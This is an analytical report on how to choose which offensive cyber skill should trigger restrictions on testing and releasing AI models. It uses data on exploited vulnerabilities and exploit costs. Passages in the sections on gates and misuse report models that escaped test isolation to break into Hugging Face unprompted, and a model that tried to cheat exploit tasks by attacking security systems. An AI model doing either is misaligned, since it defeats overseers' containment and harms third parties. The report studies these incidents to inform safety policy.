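# Which offensive cyber skill should decide how AI models are tested and released: finding flaws, writing exploits or running attacks

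## What are the parts of offensive cyber skill, and what is a gate?

Offensive cyber skill is the ability to get into computer systems without permission and do something there, such as copying data or shutting machines down. AI models now have a good deal of it. The companies that build them test for it, and when a model scores high enough, they may delay its release, limit who can use it, or tighten the conditions under which their own staff train and test it. In *Path to Astra* (2026), OpenAI put a model, GPT-6 Astra, in the top cyber category of its safety rules for the first time.

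"Cyber skill" covers several different kinds of work: finding a flaw in a program, turning that flaw into a way in, and running a break-in from start to finish. A model can be very good at one and mediocre at another, so anyone who writes a rule about dangerous cyber skill has to decide which skill to measure.

### Flaws, exploits and the public lists

A vulnerability is a mistake in software or its setup that could let someone do something they should not be able to do. An exploit is code or input that uses a vulnerability to breach security.

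A vulnerability is like a faulty front-door latch in a block of flats that does not catch in damp weather, and an exploit is like the particular push and lift that opens the door. If an intruder uses the trick before the lock's maker knows of the fault or has a replacement part, the fault is a zero-day. Once the maker has announced the fault, it is an n-day, and intruders can still use it to enter any building where the caretaker has not fitted the new latch.

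People use "zero-day" in two ways. Google Threat Intelligence Group, which tracks attackers for Google, counts only flaws that someone maliciously exploited before a public patch existed. AI developers often mean any flaw that the software's maintainers do not yet know about. OpenAI reported that Astra found and used two zero-days during a test, and these would fit the second definition even if no criminal had ever exploited them. Counts of zero-days from real attacks and from model tests therefore measure different things.

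Publicly known flaws are listed in a catalogue, where each entry, called a CVE (for Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures), has its own number. The catalogue's definition of a vulnerability covers weaknesses in the logic of software and hardware, according to *Vulnerabilities* from NIST, the US standards agency. CERT/CC, a centre that coordinates the handling of flaws, quotes a wider definition from NIST's own glossary, which also includes weaknesses in security procedures and internal controls. An office where nobody checks visitors' badges has a vulnerability under the wider definition, but it wouldn't get a CVE number.

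A much shorter list holds the known exploited vulnerabilities (KEVs), which are catalogued flaws with evidence of use in real attacks. The US cybersecurity agency CISA and the company VulnCheck each keep one. CISA's *Reducing the Significant Risk of Known Exploited Vulnerabilities* sets three conditions for entry to the agency's list: a CVE number, reliable evidence of active exploitation, and a clear remedy. A flaw with no clear remedy can therefore stay off the list however often attackers use it. Failed attempts count as exploitation, even against a decoy machine that defenders set up to attract attackers, so an entry doesn't show that any attack succeeded. A researcher's published demonstration doesn't count, and neither does how easy the flaw looks to exploit. Outsiders cannot always check the evidence. The trade publication SecurityWeek noticed entries for which no public report seemed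 to describe an attack, although CISA told it that attackers had used every flaw on the list.

### The stages of an attack

An attack on an organisation usually begins with reconnaissance, in which the attacker learns what systems the target runs and who works there. The attacker then gains access to a first machine or account. This is seldom the one the attacker is after, so the attacker moves through the network, gaining permissions and trying not to be noticed. The last stage is damage, when the attacker steals data, locks files for ransom or breaks something.

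Security specialists divide attacks more finely. The arms company Lockheed Martin splits an attack into seven stages. ATT&CK, which most AI evaluators also cite, is a public catalogue of attackers' behaviour from MITRE, a US non-profit research organisation. MITRE's *Frequently Asked Questions* dates it to 2013, when MITRE began recording what advanced attackers did inside Windows networks so that it could test ways of detecting them. The catalogue separates tactics, the attacker's goals, from techniques, the methods for reaching them. The version for company networks had 15 tactics, 227 techniques and 479 sub-techniques by October 2026, according to MITRE's *Updates* (2026). Older studies refer to 14 tactics because MITRE split one of them, Defense Evasion, in two in April 2026.

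The table below groups the 15 tactics, using MITRE's names, under the plainer stages. An attacker may skip some tactics or use them in a different order.

| Stage | ATT&CK tactics | Where the skills come in |
|---|---|---|
| Reconnaissance and preparation | Reconnaissance, Resource Development | Finding new flaws and writing exploits; choosing targets |
| Access | Initial Access, Execution | Using an exploit, or some other way in |
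| Movement inside the network | Persistence, Privilege Escalation, Stealth, Defense Impairment, Credential Access, Discovery, Lateral Movement, Command and Control | Deciding what to do next; sometimes further exploits |
| Damage | Collection, Exfiltration, Impact | Picking what to take or break, and when |

Discovery is the skill of finding previously unknown vulnerabilities. (ATT&CK uses the same name for the tactic of learning one's way around a victim's network.) Almost all the work of finding vulnerabilities happens before the attacker touches the target, and it can be done years earlier, in a different country, by someone who never attacks anybody.

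Exploit development is the skill of turning a vulnerability into a working exploit. It too belongs mostly to preparation, but an attacker who already has a foothold may need another exploit to gain higher permissions or reach the next machine. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026), an analysis by a research group that tracks AI progress, warns against conflating this skill with finding vulnerabilities and says a successful attack needs both. That is true of an attack through a new flaw, but an attacker who uses an n-day can take the flaw from the public catalogue, and one who logs in with a stolen password may need neither skill.

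Campaign orchestration is the skill of choosing, linking and adapting the steps of an attack, from first access to final damage, on one or many targets. Every row of the table involves it. Evaluators test it mainly on cyber ranges, simulated networks in which an AI agent must complete a multi-step attack. The scores don't measure orchestration alone, because OpenAI's ranges, for example, also require the agent to exploit weaknesses along the way. Orchestration can also be hard to distinguish from exploit development. Astra combined several flaws into a single route out of a browser's protective sandbox, which people in the field call "chaining". Joining flaws to defeat one machine's defences is still exploit development, and orchestration starts with deciding what to do once those defences are defeated.

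### What the three skills leave out

Much cybercrime doesn't depend on a flaw in software. Phishing, which tricks someone into handing over a password or opening a file, is a top route to first access, according to Rodriguez, Popa and colleagues (2025) in *A Framework for Evaluating Emerging Cyberattack Capabilities of AI*. Their team at Google DeepMind examined more than 12,000 real attempts to use AI in cyberattacks. Their examples include making fraudulent business emails more persuasive and inventing company profiles, neither of which is discovery or exploit development. An orchestrator may decide that a phishing message is the best way in, but writing a convincing one is a separate skill that has more to do with deception than programming.

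Attackers can also buy stolen passwords. They need infrastructure, such as rented servers, fake accounts and channels for controlling the machines they have taken over. They often need malware, and writing it is a separate skill. Criminals who want money have to negotiate a ransom or sell data, then move the proceeds without getting caught. ATT&CK has tactics for acquiring infrastructure and controlling captured machines, but its sequence ends at Impact and has no tactic for laundering a ransom.

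These omissions matter when comparing the three skills. If difficulty cashing out limits most criminals, a model that doubles their supply of exploits may change little.

### What a gate is

A gate is a rule that restricts the release, use or testing of a model when a measured capability reaches a set level, which AI developers usually call a threshold. The Frontier Model Forum's *Managing Advanced Cyber Risks in Frontier AI Frameworks* (2026), from an industry body whose members include Amazon, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI, describes four kinds of threshold, including compute, risk and outcome thresholds. A compute threshold is based on how much processing power the developer used for training. This is easy to measure, but a bigger model is not always more dangerous. A risk threshold is based on the likelihood and severity of harm, which are what people care about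 but can't estimate reliably. An outcome threshold is based on how much the model would help bring about a particular disaster.

Capability thresholds, which are based on what the model can do, fall in between and are the most common kind in cyber. Their usefulness depends on which capability is chosen. The Forum concedes that it "remains challenging" to make evaluations measure the capabilities most correlated with cyber risk. Developers' current thresholds mostly combine the skills. For instance, OpenAI's top category applies to a model that can either produce zero-day exploits or run whole attacks on well-defended targets.

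### Two decisions: release and testing

A gate can restrict a developer's internal use of a model before another gate restricts its public release, as happened with Astra. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reported that on 7 August 2026, OpenAI said it could not rule out that the unfinished model had critical cyber capabilities, and it paused internal work that did not meet stricter security requirements. According to OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), staff could run Astra only in more strongly isolated environments, with automated monitoring whenever the model had tools. The company estimated that monitoring used about a fifth as much computing power as the work being monitored. OpenAI's largest planned training run stayed on hold until 28 August.

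On 1 September OpenAI concluded that Astra did meet the critical level, but that its safeguards were good enough for release. A small group of testers would get its advanced cyber abilities first, followed by a wider programme for defenders. Everyone else would get the model with those abilities restricted. Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) reported the company's warning that the safeguards might block legitimate tasks, including some unrelated to security.

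The release decision determines which outsiders, if any, get a model and which of its abilities are switched on for them. The testing decision determines how a developer isolates and monitors the model while training and examining it. The testing decision has to rest on weaker evidence, because a developer can only learn what a model can do by running it, and the isolation and monitoring must be in place before then. Some uses fall between testing and release. A developer's own staff may use a model for everyday work long before customers do, and OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* treats this internal deployment as a stage with its own safeguards.

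### Two paths to harm: misuse and unauthorised action

In the more familiar path, people misuse a model, as when it helps a criminal or a government's hackers with an attack. In the other, the model acts without authority, and nobody involved wants an attack. OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* describes how the company's models did this during internal cyber tests with reduced safeguards. They got past the controls meant to isolate them and, without being told to target it, broke into systems at Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models.

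Misuse matters mainly for the release decision, because most would-be attackers can use a model only after it is released, unless they steal it. Unauthorised action can happen before or after release.

The paths also call for different comparisons. For misuse, the measure is uplift, which is how much more an attacker can achieve with AI than without it. A human attacker can supply what the model lacks, such as a stolen password or patience, so a model with one strong skill may be enough. When a model acts alone, the comparison is with no attack at all. The model has to manage every step itself, so orchestration seems more important on this path.

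A model's inclination to attack matters as well as its capability. OpenAI gave models very hard exploit-writing tasks in which they could cheat by attacking the surrounding security systems. An earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, tried to do so in 56% of the tests when it ran without its usual safeguards. Astra, the more capable attacker, never tried. A gate that measures only capability would rank Astra as the greater danger on both paths, and that ranking could be wrong on the second path. Ranking Astra higher is still a reasonable precaution, because a clean record in a simulation proves little about behaviour elsewhere.

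### What "predicts harm" can mean

The claim that one of the three skills predicts harm best can mean two things. It can mean that the skill appears most often in attacks that did damage, or that improving it, with everything else unchanged, would add more damage than an equal improvement in either of the others. The second meaning matters more here because a gate exists to prevent additional damage, but most of the data are about the first.

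A small calculation with invented numbers shows how far the two can diverge. Criminals make 1,000 attempts, all through software flaws. In nine attempts out of ten they have a suitable flaw, because the public catalogue is full of them. They get a working exploit for one in five of those, and they carry half of the resulting break-ins through to real damage:

1,000 × 0.9 × 0.2 × 0.5 = 90 damaging attacks.

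All of the 90 required someone to discover a flaw, so discovery is associated with harm in every case. But the total would rise only to 100 if criminals always had a suitable flaw, while doubling the success rate of exploit development would raise it to 180. When every step is necessary, the same increase in the chance of success raises the total most at the step where that chance is lowest, which is the bottleneck. Rodriguez and colleagues look for bottlenecks in a similar way, using records of real breaches and experts' estimates of the resources an attacker needs for each phase.

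Suppose the criminals also have a stolen password that works in 80% of attempts, whether or not the exploit does. The total becomes 418. Doubling the exploit's success rate now adds 18 attacks instead of 90, while raising the share of break-ins that end in damage from 50% to 60% adds about 84. The exploit works as often as before, but the criminals now have another way in, so the bottleneck has moved to orchestration.

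The number of attempts can also change. Rodriguez and colleagues distinguish capability uplift, which lets more people mount sophisticated attacks, from throughput uplift, which makes attacks faster and more numerous. A model that can run attacks unattended might turn 1,000 attempts into 10,000 without making any one of them more likely to succeed.

Records of past damage can also understate how dangerous a skill is. Finding a zero-day can take an expert months, and the need for that much work has kept the most complex attacks in the hands of well-funded groups. A skill that few attackers had the resources to use will hardly show up in those records, but it could still be the one that does the most harm if it suddenly takes much less time and money.

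A skill is a good basis for a release gate if it helps attackers clearly more than defenders, who can use the same models. If a model finds a hundred flaws for attackers and the same hundred for the software's maintainers, and the maintainers get their fixes installed first, the world is probably safer. A gate on that skill would hold back a model that reduces harm, and a high score would reveal little about which side gains more. Finding flaws is the usual example because, as Epoch AI notes, many defenders can often search in parallel, though a fix protects nobody until it is installed. The other two skills can also help defenders. Epoch AI credits the low rate of false alarms from Anthropic's model Mythos Preview partly to its ability to write exploits, which lets it check that a suspected flaw is real.

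This objection is much weaker against restrictions on testing. Outside defenders lose some time while a developer examines a model in a sealed environment, but this does not determine whether they will get the model afterwards.

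## Which vulnerabilities are exploited, and how many breaches begin with one?

Attackers use only a small share of the flaws in the public catalogue, which studies since 2013 have put somewhere between a fraction of 1% and about 6%. Yet exploiting a flaw is now the most common way for a data breach to begin. The two findings are compatible because the first is a share of all catalogued flaws and the second is a share of all breaches, and a few flaws can be used in many breaches. The low share of flaws used seems to weaken the case for basing release decisions on a model's ability to find flaws, since it suggests that criminals aren't held back by a shortage of them.

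### Catalogued flaws and attacked flaws

In the early 2010s, US government guidance told organisations to use severity scores to decide which flaws to fix first. In *My Software has a Vulnerability, should I Worry?*, Allodi and Massacci (2013) tested whether this reduced the risk of attack. They compared the 49,599 flaws then in the US catalogue with 1,277 that the security company Symantec had seen in real attacks, about 2.6% as many. They also looked at 8,122 flaws with a published demonstration exploit, and 114 targeted by exploit kits, which are packages of ready-made exploits, sold on the black market, that infect people who visit a website.

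Symantec had recorded attacks on about 76% of the flaws in the kits, compared with 4% of flaws that had a published demonstration but were not in a kit, and 2% of flaws that appeared only in the catalogue. A public demonstration therefore made little difference, but inclusion in a criminal kit was associated with a much higher rate of attack.

The comparison doesn't establish that exploit development is the skill that matters, because it is partly circular. Kit sellers choose flaws that they expect to work on many victims, and the kits then spread attacks widely enough for a company like Symantec to notice. Symantec's records left out attacks by skilled individuals on particular companies. They also showed only whether attackers had used a flaw, so a flaw behind one infection counted the same as one behind a million.

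Severity scores were poor predictors of which flaws were attacked. The standard score, CVSS, runs from 0 to 10 and reflects how much harm a flaw could cause and how easily an attacker could reach it. About half of the attacked flaws scored below 9, and a fifth scored below 6. More than half of the flaws with no recorded attack got a medium or high score. Allodi and Massacci estimated that choosing which flaws to fix by severity score alone would reduce the risk of attack by about 3%.

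### Predicting which flaws attackers will use

*Exploit Prediction Scoring System (EPSS)* (Jacobs, Romanosky and colleagues, 2019) presents the first version of EPSS, a public statistical model that estimates how likely attackers are to use each catalogued flaw. The researchers built it from 25,159 flaws published between June 2016 and June 2018. Security companies had recorded exploitation of 921 of them, or 3.7%, within a year of each flaw's publication.

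The first model used 16 facts about each flaw, including who made the software, whether the flaw let an attacker run code, and whether anyone had built an exploit for it into an attack tool. Each fact adds or subtracts points, and the total converts into a probability *p*:

ln(*p* / (1 − *p*)) = −6.18 + the points for every fact that applies

Suppose a flaw in a little-known company's product lets a remote attacker run code, and its catalogue entry has three references. Remote access adds 0.23, code execution 0.57 and the references 1.40, bringing the total to −3.98, or about a 2% probability of exploitation. A ready-made exploit in an attack tool adds 2.00 and raises the probability to 12%. If the product comes from Microsoft, another 2.44 points raise it to 61%. These are correlations, and exploitation may cause some of them, since people also build tools for flaws that criminals are already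 using.

Jacobs, Romanosky and colleagues (2023), in *Enhancing Vulnerability Prioritization*, described a much larger third version with 1,477 inputs, including the vendor, the flaw's age, the words in its description, mentions on Twitter and published exploit code. From these, a series of decision trees, each correcting the errors of those before it, estimates the probability that somebody will try to exploit the flaw in the next 30 days. The evidence comes from four networks of sensors and decoy machines around the world. Between July 2016 and December 2022, these networks recorded attempts on 12,243 of 192,035 published flaws, or 6.4%. An attempt counts even if it fails or the target doesn't have the flaw.

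The team tested the model on data from December 2022. Defenders who fixed every flaw the model scored at 0.36 or higher would have fixed 3.5% of the catalogue. Attackers tried to exploit 78.5% of those flaws that month (the team calls this efficiency), and those flaws made up 67.8% of all the flaws attackers tried to exploit (coverage). With the best cut-off for severity scores, defenders would have had to fix about four times as many flaws, with an efficiency of 6.5% and a coverage of 32.3%.

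That is a good result, but part of the task was easy. Attackers tried to exploit almost 8,000 flaws that month, about two thirds of all flaws for which the sensors had ever recorded an attempt. A model can do well by learning which old flaws stay popular, which is easier than spotting a flaw before its first known attack.

Koscinski, Nelson and colleagues (2025), in *Conflicting Scores, Confusing Signals*, took the 1,226 flaws then on CISA's list of known exploited vulnerabilities and looked up each one's EPSS score at the start of every month before CISA added it. Only 19.9% had ever reached 0.5, and 22.4% had no score at all. They also examined 600 flaws that Microsoft disclosed over four months, 13 of which were on CISA's list. Of those 13, nine had an EPSS score below 0.1, three had none, and one scored between 0.7 and 0.8.

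Low scores for attacked flaws don't by themselves show that EPSS forecasts badly. If 10,000 flaws each have a 1% chance of attack, about 100 of them will be attacked, and a perfect forecaster would have scored each of those at 0.01. EPSS also cannot score a flaw that attackers use before anyone publishes it. Some of the scores came from earlier, weaker versions of EPSS, and monthly snapshots can miss a jump in the last days before a flaw is listed. Severity scores were 7 or more for 12 of the 13 attacked Microsoft flaws, but they also put over half of all 600 flaws in their top three bands, so a high score does little to single out the flaws that will be attacked.

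Even so, defenders can't rely on a public score to predict which few flaws attackers will use. Testers who count the new flaws an AI model finds have the same problem, because two models could each find fifty flaws, and one set could be far more dangerous than the other.

### What happened when AI doubled the number of flaws

During 2026, AI models began finding flaws in old software much faster than people had, and the catalogue of known flaws grew substantially. If a shortage of known flaws had been holding attackers back, exploitation should have grown too.

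Garrity (2026), in *VulnCheck State of Exploitation 1H-2026*, counted 495 flaws that became known to be exploited in the first half of the year, 10% more than in the previous six months. The number of CVEs published grew by 45%. Garrity's employer, VulnCheck, benefits from a finding that few flaws matter because it sells exploit intelligence that helps customers identify the important ones.

The 495 flaws equal 1.4% of the roughly 35,000 CVEs published in the same half-year, down from a peak of 2.7% in late 2023. The 495 include flaws of any age, while the 35,000 are all new, so the percentage is not the share of new flaws that attackers used. VulnCheck also tracks flaws from their publication date. About 200 of those published in the first half of 2026, or around 0.6%, had evidence of exploitation within 31 days. The comparable counts were 194 for 2025 and 196 for 2024, so the count hardly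 changed while the CVE catalogue grew.

Garrity also gathered 1,061 flaws credited to AI-assisted discovery and found that attackers had used 14 of them, or 1.3%. Comparing this with the 1.4%, Garrity concludes that attackers are no more likely to use AI-found flaws than others. But the two percentages aren't directly comparable, because only the 1.3% is a true share of a fixed group of flaws. Fourteen is also so few that, given chance alone, the true rate could be anywhere from about 0.7% to 2.2%. The data don't support alarm about AI-found flaws, but they can't rule out a rate twice that of other flaws.

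Talos, the threat research unit of the network equipment company Cisco, found a similar gap using CISA's shorter list. Rosendahl (2026) reported in *The Q3 Vulnerability Pulse* that CVEs had risen 105% in a year, while additions to CISA's list had risen 37%. The list had grown by 30% the year before, so its growth accelerated only slightly.

The gap between disclosed and exploited flaws is widest in Microsoft's monthly releases. *There's only so much code* (Dontje, 2026) counted 975 flaws in the September 2026 release, of which attackers had exploited three. October's release had 1,415 flaws, one of them exploited, according to Hinton (2026), in *Vulnerability Counts Doubled. Exploited Flaws Rose 37%, Talos Says*. Of the 600 Microsoft flaws from 2024 that Koscinski and colleagues studied, 13 were exploited, or about three a month. The releases are now several times larger but contain about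 as many exploited flaws, although the recent flaws have had less time to be added to lists of exploited ones.

### Google's different reading

Google Threat Intelligence Group's *Vulnerability Discovery and Exploitation Trends in the AI Era* (2026), which covers January 2025 to August 2026, reports that AI is measurably changing the pace of exploitation as well as discovery.

*The vulnerabilities AI finds are the ones attackers want* (Markovic, 2026) reports that monthly disclosures rose from 5,045 in January 2026 to 10,740 in August. Google saw attackers use only 0.23% of the flaws disclosed that year. But it recorded 141 exploited flaws in the first eight months of 2026, compared with 127 in all of 2025, an increase from about 11 a month to nearly 18. The number of exploited flaws that Google rates high-risk rose from 28 in 2025 to 75 in those eight months, so the monthly rate quadrupled.

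So Google saw more exploitation, while VulnCheck saw a steady number of quick attacks. Google's list is much shorter, so changes in which attacks its analysts happen to see could shift the total a good deal. But the rise in high-risk flaws, which matter most, is too large to dismiss for that reason.

The researchers measured the rise, but AI's role in it is conjecture. They think most of the growth comes from n-days, and Greig (2026), in *Google*, quotes them as saying it is "possible" that attackers find AI useful for quickly turning published fixes and announcements into exploits. Later evidence is mixed. A November report by Google and its subsidiary Mandiant describes an AI framework that exploited already patched flaws without human input, according to Markovic (2026), in *Google finds AI agent writing and launching exploits*. Townsend (2026), in *High-Severity Flaws Exploited in Three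 Days as Ransomware Dominates Q3*, reported that the security company Rapid7 saw AI in just 8% of the incidents it tracked from July to September. Investigators may well miss AI that an attacker used only in preparation.

Google is right that n-days account for most of the rise in exploited flaws, but only by a small margin if the totals include zero-days. The average number of zero-days exploited each month rose from 8 to 11, which would be about three of the seven extra flaws. N-days would account for the other four or so.

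The various exploitation rates differ partly because the researchers gave attackers different amounts of time and accepted different evidence.

| Source | Exploited flaws | Divided by | Result | Time allowed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Allodi and Massacci | 1,277 seen by Symantec | 49,599 catalogued flaws | 2.6% | Any |
| Jacobs and colleagues, first EPSS | 921 | 25,159 flaws published 2016–18 | 3.7% | One year from publication |
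| Jacobs and colleagues, third EPSS | 12,243 with any recorded attempt | 192,035 catalogued flaws | 6.4% | Six and a half years of records |
| Garrity | 495 newly exploited, of any age | About 35,000 CVEs published in the first half of 2026 | 1.4% | Not a share of the new flaws |
| Garrity | About 200 | The same 35,000 | 0.6% | 31 days from publication |
| Google Threat Intelligence Group | One in 431 | Flaws disclosed January–August 2026 | 0.23% | Eight months at most |

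### What attackers choose

A third of VulnCheck's newly exploited flaws were in content management systems, the software that runs many websites, and many of these were in WordPress plugins. Attackers also targeted network edge devices, such as routers, firewalls and remote-access gateways, which sit between an organisation's network and the internet. Networking gear accounted for 27% of the flaws in Rosendahl's analysis of CISA's list, and edge and security appliances accounted for 14% of the exploited flaws in Google's data.

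These products have to accept connections from strangers, so an attacker can reach them without first getting inside the network. Many organisations run the same products, which lets attackers reuse an exploit. Edge devices also give attackers a way into the systems behind them. Google's definition of a high-risk flaw combines several of these properties. The exploit works reliably and on a wide scale, directly affects the target, and meets no major obstacle.

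A product's popularity doesn't fully explain how often attackers exploit its flaws. In the first EPSS data, attackers had used 21.2% of Microsoft's flaws within a year but only 0.8% of Apple's and 0.8% of Google's, although all three companies have huge numbers of users. The EPSS paper suggests that Microsoft's long history as a target plays a part, along with how widely people use its products.

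AI products are a newer target. VulnCheck found 28 newly exploited flaws in software for building models, connecting to them or running agents. These programs often hold passwords and company data. Attackers who broke into one of them, Langflow, collected credentials and installed cryptocurrency-mining software.

The flaws that AI finds look similar to the ones attackers want. Half of the flaws that Google identified as probably AI-discovered let an attacker run code remotely, compared with 26% of the rest. The researchers say this is largely because the people running the searches point their AI agents at important infrastructure. Attackers could also use AI agents to search that infrastructure for flaws.

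### How breaches begin

Counts of flaws don't measure how much harm exploitation does, so we also need a count of breaches. Verizon's *Vulnerability exploitation top breach entry point, 2026 industry-wide DBIR finds* (2026) summarises the telecoms company's yearly study of data breaches. Attackers began 31% of the breaches by exploiting a vulnerability, which overtook stolen credentials as an entry point for the first time in the study's 19 years. The full study puts credential abuse at 13%. The incidents run only to October 2025, before the models that filled the catalogue in 2026, so those models did not cause the change.

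Attackers can exploit about one flaw in a hundred and still start nearly a third of breaches that way, because they use the same flaw on many victims. According to Hinton, Talos makes this point too, saying that attackers need only enough working flaws to reach their targets. The best-known example is the 2021 flaw in Log4j, which is a single entry in any list of exploited flaws. Log4j is a small logging component that programmers had built into a vast range of software. Many organisations did not know they had it and had to search for it before they could fix it.

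Verizon's figure is evidence that exploits matter, but it is much weaker evidence that discovery does. Attackers don't have to discover n-days, and a third of the exploited flaws in Rosendahl's analysis dated from 2025 or earlier. In VulnCheck's data, 23% of newly exploited flaws had evidence of exploitation on or before the day of publication. For the other 77%, the first evidence came later, when attackers could have read about the flaw. Verizon's figure also doesn't explain the later stages of a breach, and more than two thirds of breaches began without an exploited flaw.

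### What the lists of exploited flaws leave out

A flaw reaches one of these lists only when somebody notices an attack, recognises which flaw the attacker used and reports it. CISA's list is especially incomplete. Jacobs and colleagues found that in December 2022 it covered only 5.9% of the flaws that their sensors had recorded attempts to exploit. Some of those attempts may have been harmless scanning by researchers, which the sensors cannot tell apart from attacks. But VulnCheck runs real vulnerable machines as decoys, and in the first half of 2026 it saw attackers use 61 of the year's newly listed flaws against those machines, of which CISA had listed 12.

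The sensors also miss some attacks. Most detect an attack by its signature, a known pattern that somebody has to write first, so they cannot detect attacks on flaws that have no signature. They mostly monitor internet-facing equipment in company networks and are less likely to detect attacks on medical devices, factory controls or a single laptop. A quiet intrusion by a government's hackers could escape all of them.

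Which flaws are listed also depends on who is looking for them. Two WordPress security companies, Patchstack and Wordfence, first reported 90 of VulnCheck's 495 flaws. Garrity links the sharp rise in exploited flaws since 2024 to such companies registering many more WordPress flaws in the catalogue. The one-third share for content management systems partly reflects how closely these companies watch WordPress, although attackers certainly do target websites.

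Evidence of exploitation also arrives late. More than 20,000 of the roughly 61,000 flaws behind Google's 0.23% were published in July and August 2026, so about a third had been public for less than two months when the count ended. Sources differ on how much this delay matters. Half of the flaws newly added to VulnCheck's list of exploited flaws had been published more than 80 days earlier, while Rapid7 found that 71% of exploitation starts within a week of disclosure (Pogorelec, 2026, *71% of vulnerability exploitation starts within a week of disclosure*). If VulnCheck's figure is closer to right, the rates for 2026 will rise noticeably as the year's flaws age.

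### Does discovery therefore matter little?

The 2026 data come close to a natural experiment, because the supply of published flaws roughly doubled while the number that attackers used within a month stayed at about 200. This is decent evidence that ordinary attackers already had all the public flaws they could use. Sensors also missed attacks in 2024, so missed attacks would undermine this conclusion only if sensors now miss a larger share. That could be happening, since people have to write signatures for a catalogue that grows by 10,000 flaws a month, but nobody has shown it.

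The experiment mainly tested defenders' discoveries, because researchers and software companies find and report most published flaws, often with a fix ready. A flaw that a criminal finds and keeps secret enters the catalogue only after somebody else finds it or catches the criminal using it. If the system for reporting and fixing flaws were working, we would expect a large rise in defenders' discoveries to bring little extra exploitation. That result is weak evidence about what would happen if attackers' discoveries rose as much. In May 2026 Google reported the first attacker it had caught with a zero-day exploit that it believed AI had helped develop. The attacker had planned to use it widely, and Google thinks it may have prevented this by finding the exploit first.

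Zero-day counts are a better guide to attackers' own discoveries, but their trends differ between sources. Google's monthly average rose from 8 to 11. In VulnCheck's data, the share of exploited flaws with evidence of attack by publication day fell from 29% in 2025 to 23%. In CISA's list, the share of each year's flaws that the agency added on the day of publication rose two points to 29%. The definitions differ, and all three numbers can change as investigators uncover old incidents, as Google Threat Intelligence Group warns about its own zero-day counts. The data show no sign of a huge increase in attackers' discoveries up to the summer of 2026, but could easily miss a moderate one.

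A low exploitation rate would also not be reassuring if the rare exploited flaw did enormous damage. Another flaw like Log4j would not change any percentage in the table above. Assessments of a model's skill at finding flaws should therefore focus less on how many it finds than on whether it can find one in widely used, internet-facing software that an attacker can exploit reliably without logging in.

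Defenders' discoveries can also help attackers. In early 2026 an AI research agent called Hacktron found a flaw of this dangerous kind in remote-access software from BeyondTrust. The flaw was made public in the usual way, and Markovic reports that one group of attackers was exploiting it within four days and five more within a week, and that they stole data and installed malicious programs. The six groups didn't need to find the flaw themselves, but they did need a working exploit before their victims installed the fix.

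## What does exploitation cost an attacker?

An attacker who uses a software flaw may have to spend money or working time on five tasks: finding the flaw, writing an exploit that works reliably, keeping it working, reaching machines that have the flaw, and turning access into money or intelligence. Few attackers spend on all five. The groups that attacked BeyondTrust's software spent nothing on finding the flaw, and a criminal who rents a ready-made exploit kit pays somebody else for most of the technical work. An exploit that took less money or time would therefore help some attackers more than others, depending on which of these tasks they spend on now.

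### Making a zero-day exploit by hand

The most detailed figures from before AI come from RAND, a US research organisation. In *Zero Days, Thousands of Nights*, Ablon and Bogart (2017) studied more than 200 zero-day exploits dating from 2002 to 2016, which came from a private group of exploit developers.

The records include the time from finding the flaw to having a fully working exploit for 159 of the exploits. The median was 22 days. Almost a third took a week or less, 10% took more than 90 days, and the slowest took 955 days. These are calendar days, so they may include months when a developer had put the exploit aside. The two slowest took two years or more because of reliability problems. One of them repeatedly worked in the lab but failed on real targets.

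The group had not recorded how long it searched for each flaw, so Ablon and Bogart asked six teams, companies and individuals in the business. The answers ranged from two weeks to three months, with an average of around a month. Ablon and Bogart then put a price on the labour, assuming a developer on $150,000 a year whose employer pays another 40% in overheads. That comes to about $805 per working day:

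$805 × (21.45 days searching + 15.73 days writing the exploit) ≈ $29,900

On these figures, discovery accounts for 58% of the labour and exploit development for 42%. The split is rough, since half of it is based on six conversations.

The $29,900 estimate is also too low as an average. It leaves out equipment, searches that found nothing and exploits that never worked. Failed searches were common enough that teams had a routine for them. Someone would look at a product for a week to a month, then hand it to a colleague, and the team would shelve it after two or three rounds. The estimate also uses the median development time, so the few very slow exploits don't raise it as much as they would raise a mean.

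### How long an exploit lasts

Zero-day exploits stayed publicly unknown for 6.9 years on average (95% confidence interval 5.4 to 8.8 years). A quarter stayed unknown for less than about 18 months, and another quarter for more than nine and a half years. In a typical year, outsiders found and disclosed about 5.7% of the flaws in the group's stock.

These two results are hard to reconcile, because a steady 5.7% a year would imply an average life of about 17 years. They differ probably because the 5.7% is a median of yearly rates that varied a lot, and because its base seems to include exploits of unknown status. Both results also count only public disclosure, so a foreign government could have known about any of these flaws for years without affecting either number.

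An exploit can also stop working while its flaw is still secret, because programmers change the surrounding code for unrelated reasons. Exploit developers therefore have to keep adapting their work to new versions of the software. One team told Ablon and Bogart that it liked its flaws to disappear after about 18 months, because its customers then had to buy new exploits.

If an exploit costs $30,000 and lasts 6.9 years, it costs about $4,300 per year of use, before maintenance. AI could reduce both the development cost and the lifespan. If many people run similar models on the same software, they will probably find many of the same flaws, and defenders will fix them. An exploit that still cost $30,000 but lasted one year would cost about seven times as much per year, so development costs would have to fall to about a seventh to keep the yearly cost of a stockpile the same.

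### What buyers paid

Ablon and Bogart also collected prices from the grey market, where developers and brokers sell exploits to governments. Most exploits sold for $50,000 to $100,000, well above the labour cost. They attribute most of the price to scarcity and to how badly the customer wants the exploit. Their price data are weak, though. Sellers often exaggerate to anyone who might publish the number, while one firm said it charged three to five times the prices that Zerodium, a well-known broker, listed publicly.

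Exploits for known flaws were far cheaper. Allodi (2017), in *Economic Factors of Vulnerability Trade and Exploitation*, studied a Russian criminal forum from July 2010 to April 2017. The sample contained 89 exploits for 57 catalogued flaws, in 38 packages priced from $100 to $8,000 each. Single exploits were usually sold outright, while exploit kits, which held about seven exploits on average, were rented for a week to a month.

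| What was for sale | Buyers | Price | Source and date |
|---|---|---|---|
| Complete set of zero-day exploits for an iPhone | Governments | Rarely as much as $1 million | Ablon and Bogart, 2017 |
| Most other zero-day exploits | Governments | $50,000–100,000, some up to $300,000 | Ablon and Bogart, 2017 |
| Zero-day exploit for Adobe Flash | Criminals | $30,000–50,000 | Ablon and Bogart, 2017 |
| Exploit for a known flaw in Microsoft Office | Criminals | $3,195 on average | Allodi, 2010–17 |
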